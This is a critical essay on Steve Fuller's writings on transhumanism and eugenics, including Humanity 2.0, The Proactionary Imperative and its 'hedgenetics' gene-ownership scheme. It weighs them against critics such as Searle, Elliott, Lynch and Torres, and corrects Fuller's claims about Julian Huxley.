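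The 2009 paper contains almost the same sentence, but there Fuller is describing how eugenicists and enhancement planners look at people. He goes on to observe that the biblical and Kantian idea of human dignity now survives largely as a set of "side constraints" on research. He compares this with the change in the word "producer", which once meant the worker who created value and came to mean the manager who organised workers, and he recalls Marx's protest that workers had become alienated from their labour. He would hardly have picked that comparison if he wanted readers to welcome dignity's reduced role. A footnote also refers readers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas for the humanist reply. Unless Fuller changed the argument for the book, Searle has mistaken a description for a recommendation.

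Near the end of the paper, however, Fuller takes a side by approving of Harris's view that people have a duty to take part in enhancement research. He imagines participation gaining "the status of jury duty", which is compulsory. He also wants welfare systems to take up enhancements quickly, restrict access outside those systems and insure people against the risks, and he hopes that any failures will be smaller than those of past eugenics. Insurance would help people harmed by an enhancement without giving them the right to refuse one.

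Kant held that we must never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. Researchers use a patient who volunteers for a drug trial as a means to knowledge, but they still respect her as an end if she understands the risks and can say no. Kant's rule therefore permits enhancement research, even for the public benefit, but forbids forced sterilisation and the Nazi doctors' experiments. It also counts heavily against a duty to enrol in research.

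Consent removes only part of the objection, however. Eugenicists judge what people of a certain kind are worth to everyone else before deciding whether more of them should be born. Even if nobody sterilises a disabled woman, she still lives under a policy that treats her as a burden on others.

Dignity can keep its standing as a side constraint, though Fuller seems to think otherwise. Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher who made the phrase familiar in 1974, used it to express Kant's principle as a limit that no amount of benefit can outweigh. A government could pursue longer and healthier lives as hard as it liked within such a limit. The danger is that governments will abandon the limit once the benefits look large enough, as the states that sterilised people did.

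The best case for Fuller comes from a later reply to a critic, *Social Epistemology for Theodicy without Deference* (Fuller, 2016). He reads Kant's ethics as the frame of mind of a good voter, who asks what would be right for everybody instead of voting for his or her own interests. He suggests that a eugenicist does the same with the laws of genetics. A couple thinking about another child would ask whether the birth would benefit everyone, and would decide against it if not. On this reading, nobody uses anybody else, because people adopt a common end and apply it to themselves, much as citizens vote for a tax that they will have to pay.

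This is closer to Galton's hope for a eugenic conscience than to anything the German government did. But the comparison with voting fails because Kant bases equality on the rational will every person has, whatever their body is like, while the laws of genetics distribute burdens unequally. Fuller himself notes that Kant would have us recognise such a will in the disadvantaged too. A healthy voter and a voter with a hereditary disease might ask the same question in the same public spirit, but only the second would have to give up having children.

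### The image of Nazi Germany

Fuller writes on page 244 of *Humanity 2.0*, as quoted by Searle, that "we must envisage" a possible change in the "normative image of Nazi Germany", meaning how people judge it morally. He compares this to what the sociologist Barrington Moore described for the French Revolution. He says this is not easy and that there have been only "the barest hints" of rehabilitation, helped by the deaths of people who had experienced Nazism.

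Moore argued in 1966 that the violence of the Revolution helped make democracy possible by breaking the power of the landed nobility. A historian who accepts this may judge the Revolution more kindly than people who lived through the Terror did. Fuller presumably means that later generations may likewise judge Nazi Germany by what came after it.

In the lines Searle quotes, Fuller is making a prediction. With "We must envisage", he asks readers to take a possibility seriously, and someone who dreaded that possibility could make the same remark about witnesses. Searle asks whether the witnesses' deaths make us wiser "in Fuller's eyes", but Fuller says only that they make rehabilitation easier. In *Was Nazi Evil Unique?* Searle goes further, saying that Fuller wants us to see the Nazis as a "political forerunner" of transhumanism. Fuller does not say that in the quoted lines either.

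The comparison with France is still poor. Moore could point to something the violence there had achieved, but it is hard to find an equivalent for the Nazis. Searle mentions that some academics have credited the regime for its early stance on smoking and cancer. But nobody had to be murdered to establish that smoking causes cancer, so a historian can credit the research without judging the regime any less harshly.

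There is more evidence for Searle's broader charge, that Fuller lets history excuse atrocity. *Humanity 2.0* uses theodicy, the attempt to reconcile the existence of evil with a just God. According to Remedios (2013), whose review is otherwise friendly, Fuller advises people to "suffer smart" and praises "moral entrepreneurs", who did harm and then turned it to good. One of his examples is Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary during the Vietnam War, who later ran the World Bank. Remedios points out that many poor countries could not repay what McNamara lent them.

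In the 2016 reply, Fuller explains that he likes theodicy because it turns evil into error, from which people can learn. When someone learns from their own mistake, the person who benefits is usually the one who suffered from it. In the Holocaust, the victims suffered and any lessons went to others. After the war, judges at the trial of the Nazi doctors set out rules requiring voluntary consent to medical experiments. Those rules did a great deal of good but do nothing to justify the experiments. Fuller could agree with that and keep most of what he wants, but he defends a tradition in which a sufferer's plight serves a higher purpose. That treats the sufferer as a means in the way Kant ruled out.

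He also writes there that Nazi atrocities "cloud our judgement" about eugenics, as do the crude ideas of ability and disability that welfare-state eugenicists held. He nevertheless thinks the world is moving towards eugenic self-restraint and that this leads "to a better place". By 2016, at least, he was recommending voluntary eugenics. The atrocities may well cloud people's judgement of embryo screening, but they are also the best available evidence of what a state can do once it begins to rank lives.

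### How other reviewers read the book

Remedios's account of the book is also hard to reconcile with the idea that Fuller sees the Nazis as forerunners. Remedios says that, for Fuller, humanity consists of organised resistance to natural selection through projects such as Christianity, the university and the state, and that redistribution of wealth is essential to it. Hitler believed that such resistance was a Jewish deception, so Fuller takes the opposite side on the question that mattered most to Hitler. Fuller's defence of eugenics complicates this contrast, because in 2016 he describes eugenics as people internalising natural selection. Someone who gives up having children for that reason may not feel that humanity has resisted natural selection.

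Searle also misreads Fuller when he accuses him of wanting to win people over to transhumanism by deception, through public discussions that "inoculate" them against alarm. In the 2009 version, Fuller is describing how discussions of future nanotechnology may affect the people who attend them, and he warns that they could cause a backlash. Searle's criticism of Fuller over Utilitaria is better supported. In 2009 Fuller used Utilitaria to show where Harris's premises might lead, but on page 228 of the book, as Searle quotes it, Fuller suggests thinking "more imaginatively (aka divinely)" about how parts of individuals might serve the greatest good.

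Other readers interpreted Fuller's *Humanity 2.0* differently. Robert Frodeman, a scholar of interdisciplinary research, endorsed it for showing how science and industry seek to make a new humanity that is both their product and their customer, so he read Fuller as diagnosing this effort. Remedios called the book a milestone in Fuller's work but doubted that the public would accept the engineering of life as a way of sharing in God's mind. A scientist who reviewed it for the Progress Educational Trust found it hard going and often felt that Fuller was selling his own ideas.

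Neither Remedios nor the reviewer of *Humanity 2.0* in *Times Higher Education* (2012) raised eugenics or Nazism. The reviewer objected mainly to the theology, which seemed unlikely to persuade nonbelievers, but also complained that Fuller never gets beyond "the simplest question of benefit versus risk" in assessing the technology. That complaint is relevant to eugenics too, because a total of benefits and risks does not show whether the same people receive both.

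## The Proactionary Imperative and its critics, 2014 to 2026

In *The Proactionary Imperative*, Fuller and Lipińska (2014) defend transhumanism as a programme for taking more risks with human biology, and devote a chapter to "recovering the science of eugenics". Veronika Lipińska came from Warwick's law department, and the book's most original proposal is a legal scheme for owning genes.

### Up and down instead of left and right

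Under the precautionary principle, which has influenced European Union law on health and the environment, governments hold back a new technology when it may do serious harm, even without proof. The philosopher Max More proposed the opposite in 2004, after President George W. Bush's bioethics council urged scientists to lower their ambitions for enhancing people. More's "proactionary principle" is to protect the freedom to innovate and to consider the opportunities people lose by waiting.

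Fuller (2014), in *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State*, pictures humanity as a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably". In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he says he would keep precaution as a "side constraint" on innovation, with the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to enforce it in a particular case. This is much weaker than Nozick's side constraint, which holds however large the benefits are, because a research subject who relied on Fuller's version would have to win the argument for enforcing it every time.

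Fuller expects a political divide over attitudes to risk to replace the one between left and right. In *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, the first half of his Breakthrough Institute interview, he divides the left into technocrats and communitarians, and the right into libertarians and traditionalists. Technocrats and libertarians would form a proactionary "up-wing", and communitarians and traditionalists a precautionary "down-wing". He took the terms from FM-2030, a futurist who wanted humans to settle other worlds.

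In *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, David and Meredith doubt that the division is new, because the left has always contained both romantics and technocrats, the Fabians among them. They add that arguments about distribution would end only if technology abolished scarcity. Their review was part of a symposium in the journal *Sociology*, along with reviews by Michael Hauskeller (2015) and Daniel Chernilo (2016). Fuller himself saw an obstacle to his alliance in 2014, which was that rich libertarians in Silicon Valley were moving further from the state while progressive technocrats still depended on the unions.

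The two halves of the up-wing also disagree about who should control heredity. Libertarian transhumanists defend "morphological freedom", the right to alter one's own body. Searle writes in Utopia or Dystopia's *God’s a Hedge fund Manager, and I’m a Lab Rat* that Fuller and Lipińska think this freedom will bring neither rapid modernisation nor the mass support that earlier great changes enjoyed. This fits Fuller's earlier case against bioliberalism. Scalambrino (2014), in *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska*, quotes the statement "Yes, this is eugenics" from page 128 of *The Proactionary Imperative*. Fuller and Lipińska add that they mean neither the "classical state-authoritarian version" nor the laissez-faire "designer baby" kind.

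It is unclear how far they would stay from the authoritarian version. Fuller says in the interview that he has "no principled objection to the coercive exercise of power" as long as the powerful propose a positive goal by which others can judge them. The legislators who passed sterilisation laws could have met that condition, since they wanted a healthier population.

### A path not taken

Fuller and Lipińska (2014), in *Proactionary Biology*, explain that their book about the future spends so much time on the past because they want to put counterfactual history to practical use. They want historians to look for a moment when people made a choice whose results now seem inevitable, and to show that those people could have chosen differently. The proactionary then argues that present circumstances resemble that moment closely enough for us to take the other path.

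*The Proactionary Imperative* proposes keeping the early eugenic reformers' ambition to improve a whole population and their willingness to use government for experiments. Fuller describes the Progressive movement, the New Deal and the Great Society as stages in the growth of an American "proactionary state", and says the book's last chapter can be read as proposing the next stage. He would also keep Galton's hope that people will consider the common good when deciding whether to have children. The book proposes dropping authoritarian control, and Fuller has since disowned the early eugenicists' crude ideas of disability.

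They are less clear about which traits they would favour. Fuller says they wrote, "only half facetiously", that the policies of the early progressives would breed "natural born liberals". Even as a half-serious idea, this is worrying, because a government that selected for political temperament would be choosing its own future voters.

Britain's eugenicists never got their sterilisation law, which supports the premise that history could have gone differently. But the Catholics and labour activists who opposed the law were mostly, in Fuller's scheme, traditionalists and communitarians, whom he now places at the down-wing pole. Anyone who wants to resume eugenics without its crimes would therefore seem to need a strong precautionary opposition, yet Fuller wants to put the burden of proof on that opposition.

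For their method to work, Fuller and Lipińska also need today's choice to be as open as the earlier one, but they need today's genetics to be better, or they would have little reason to expect a better result. Better genetics would correct Davenport's mistakes about single genes, but it would not remove the temptation of "socialism on the cheap", which is as strong now as it was in 1912. And if the earlier outcome was a matter of choice, people could choose badly again.

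### Hedgenetics

Fuller and Lipińska answer the question of control with "hedgenetics", under which people would hold property rights in their genomes and groups with shared genes could pool them.

Suppose 300 people in a few related families carry a rare variant that keeps their cholesterol low, and a drug company wants to copy its effect. At present the company can study one willing carrier, patent the resulting drug and owe the other 299 nothing. Under hedgenetics, the law would first allow patents on genes, dropping the distinction between an invention and a discovery. It would then apply what the authors call "the reverse logic" and give the rights to the carriers instead of the company. The carriers would bargain as a group, so the company could not set them against one another, and they would share the income. In return they would accept a "duty of genetic stewardship".

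The name comes from hedge funds, and Scalambrino explains that the scheme should protect owners against changes in the value of their genetic information. A pool of people with the same variant would do this badly, because if a rival found a cheaper way to lower cholesterol, the variant would lose its value for all 300 at once. To hedge against that, they would have to pool their rights with people who carry different genes, and the group would no longer have a single shared interest. A same-variant pool would still help its members bargain and spread the risk that some carriers of a disease gene fall ill while others do not.

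David and Meredith find a paradox in collective ownership. If the purpose is to keep genes out of corporate hands by putting them in the public domain, they ask, why call them intellectual property? Fuller does not answer this in the interview, but free software suggests a fairly good answer. Programmers who write it keep the copyright so that they can forbid anyone to make the program private, and a group of carriers could likewise hold a patent to keep research open. But unlike a programmer, who can choose whether to release a program, a carrier shares the variant with relatives who may not want to join the pool or let anyone study it.

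The argument for patents in *The Proactionary Imperative* is weaker. Page 121 says that if the law does not allow them, "no laws can be invoked when abuse occurs". But rules on consent, privacy and discrimination can protect people without making anybody an owner. In 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that Myriad Genetics could not patent two natural genes linked to breast cancer merely because it had isolated them. Because nobody owned the genes, other laboratories soon began to offer the test, which benefited patients. Scalambrino, who otherwise admires the book, also worries that politicians might allow the patents but never give them to the carriers.

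Stewardship is the part of hedgenetics that most resembles the old eugenics. Fuller says in the Breakthrough Institute's interview that the bearer of a genome would be "held responsible" for it, which for carriers of a valuable variant might mean agreeing to reasonable research. A disease gene is closer to a debt than to capital, and a pool that paid for its members' care would save money if fewer of them had affected children. Sparrow's worry about taxpayers would then also apply, on a smaller scale, to relatives.

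### Who takes the risks

Fuller argues that experiments, simulations and clinical trials cannot replace what people learn by intervening in the real world, especially when they combine several new technologies. He and Lipińska therefore consider a "right" or "duty" to take part in science. A right would let a dying patient try an unproven drug, but under a duty the state could enlist people who don't want to take part.

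The bioethicist Carl Elliott collected the book's harshest passages in a *New Scientist* review, excerpted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *A manifesto for playing god with human evolution*. Fuller and Lipińska foresee "mass surveillance and experimentation" and accept that many people "may turn out to have been used or sacrificed for science". Elliott objects that they show little awareness of how this sounds to disabled people and ethnic minorities, whose mistreatment led to today's research rules. He mentions the Tuskegee study, in which American government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades, and asks who will take the risks.

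Fuller responds to such worries by proposing to combine risk-taking on the scale of our ancestors' "often outright violent experiments" with better monitoring of the results and adequate compensation for "those violated in the process". Money can help people injured in an experiment, but not those killed. He responds that the value of a life is not reducible to living it, and that a proactionary state would honour the legacy of people who took risks. That might satisfy a volunteer, but it offers very little to somebody who took part out of duty.

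He also wants to rethink the social safety net. He writes that proactionaries want a world in which people "are not protected from the worst consequences of their actions" but are recognized for having done their best. In 2004 he had argued, more plausibly, that people take chances when they know others will share the losses if they fail. Without the safety net, most people would probably become more cautious, and those who still volunteered would tend to be rich people who could afford to fail or poor people who needed the fee.

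Lynch (2016), in *Social Epistemology Transformed*, expects much the same result, a "techno-experimental eugenics" that favours a select few while many others suffer from failed enhancements and pollution. Lynch thinks Fuller has abandoned an earlier, better position, in which the public would direct science towards human needs. Fuller answered at length on theodicy, but on this point he said only that humanity would take "several significant hits along the way" and that the longer it beats the odds, the likelier it is that "we know what we're doing".

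That inference is weak. Suppose a reckless species runs a 1 per cent risk of an unrecoverable loss in each round of experiment. Its chance of surviving 100 rounds is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. A perfectly skilled species would certainly survive, so surviving 100 rounds favours skill over recklessness by less than three to one. Fuller's gambler is safe only if he can recover from every loss, and to know that in advance he would have to ask the same questions as precautionary regulators.

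Searle, who considers this Fuller's most morally serious book, doubts that the sacrifices would even achieve their purpose, because if weak rules on human experiments sped up medicine, the Soviet Union or China should have been among the most medically advanced countries. The comparison is rough, since those countries also differed from the West in wealth and much else. But Fuller and Lipińska propose exposing people to harm, so they should supply evidence of the benefit, and Searle finds that they assume it.

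Searle also accuses them of genetic determinism, citing the writer Ramez Naam, who points out that thousands of genes influence a trait such as intelligence and that changing them may have side effects. Naam's example was that raising intelligence might raise the risk of schizophrenia, but later studies found that variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with a slightly lower risk. His general point about side effects still holds, though it is a stronger objection to editing genes than to choosing between embryos, since polygenic screening already takes many genes into account.

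The book's neglect of children is harder to excuse. Searle notes that it hardly discusses parents' rights or protections for children, although eugenics has always been about reproduction. Unlike an adult who volunteers for an experimental treatment, a child whose parents altered the embryo never agreed to the change, but lives with the outcome and may pass it on. Under hedgenetics, the child would presumably also inherit a share in the family's genes and the duties attached to it.

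### Fuller on Huxley

In *The Fork on the Road for Homo Futura*, an essay published in December 2013, a few months before the book, Fuller set out the choice between changing our genes and leaving our bodies behind. He imagines an entrepreneur in 1900 who could invest in either genetically improved horses or cars. He likens Julian Huxley to the investor in horses, because Huxley wanted to improve the human body and never thought of doing without it. He likens transhumanists who hope to move human minds into computers to Henry Ford.

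Fuller presents Huxley as a eugenicist who wanted to release untapped human potential, not reinforce racial prejudice. As evidence, he says that Huxley was the principal author of UNESCO's 1950 statement on race and helped several biologists who had worked in Nazi Germany, including the animal behaviour researcher Konrad Lorenz, avoid charges at Nuremberg.

The claim about UNESCO is wrong. The anthropologist Ashley Montagu was the statement's rapporteur and revised its text, and the published version lists Huxley only among the scholars who sent criticisms. Fuller gives no source for the claim about Lorenz, and it looks doubtful. Lorenz had joined the Nazi party and written in support of its racial policy, but he was a Soviet prisoner of war from 1944 to 1948, including during the main Nuremberg trial.

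Fuller could have supported his point about race by citing *We Europeans*, which Huxley did co-write. His point about untapped potential is weaker, because Huxley had once wanted to sterilise people whose potential he thought too low.

### Whether transhumanism is eugenics

Transhumanists usually deny that they are eugenicists, because the state would not make the choices. Fuller and Lipińska agree with many of their critics that genetic enhancement is eugenics but, unlike those critics, do not treat the word as a reproach.

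Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, also applies the word "eugenics" to proposals for replacing biological humans with digital beings. Torres's examples come from Silicon Valley. When an interviewer asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should endure, he hesitated, then said he wanted people to transform their whole bodies. Torres contrasts this with the old eugenicists, who wanted certain groups within the species to dominate. "Digital eugenicists" go further than Thiel and would give up biology altogether, by uploading human minds or building artificial intelligences to succeed us.

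If eugenics means influencing who is born, uploading an adult's mind does not qualify, but building successors comes closer. Torres quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who says he has met AI researchers who believe that having human babies is unethical because it distracts parents from the AI of the future. This is a judgement about who should be born, since it implies that nobody should. The word "eugenics" also suits the views of anyone who ranks kinds of being and wants the better kind to replace the worse. But this broad use leaves out features that made historical eugenics distinctive, such as its interest in heredity and its power over other people's families.

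Torres's stronger objection to uploading is that the upload might not be the same person, since a self, unlike a program, apparently cannot be in two places at once. This exposes a flaw in Fuller's comparison with the horse and the car, because a traveller who changes vehicles remains the same person.

Robert Frodeman, who had endorsed *Humanity 2.0*, complained in 2020 that transhumanists try to improve cognition and technology instead of trying to make people more honest, empathetic or kind. In *Blank and Pitiless*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he adds that the god Fuller wants us to resemble is all-knowing and all-manipulating, but not all-caring. The complaint applies whether transhumanists use genes or computers, because either way somebody has to decide which human qualities are worth keeping.

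Fuller's idea of humanity makes that decision more serious. In *On a Study of Steve Fuller*, a sympathetic review of a book about him, Malapi-Nelson (2018) explains that Fuller sees humanity as a project that could outlast *Homo sapiens*. In his account, members of our species have to earn their humanity, and many fail. Fuller seems aware of the danger, since he said in 2014 that the bigger threat in his worldview lay in how we respond to people who wish to stay "unenhanced" and still keep the dignity set out in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The Declaration grants them that dignity from birth, but if people must earn their humanity, it is not obvious what entitles them to it.
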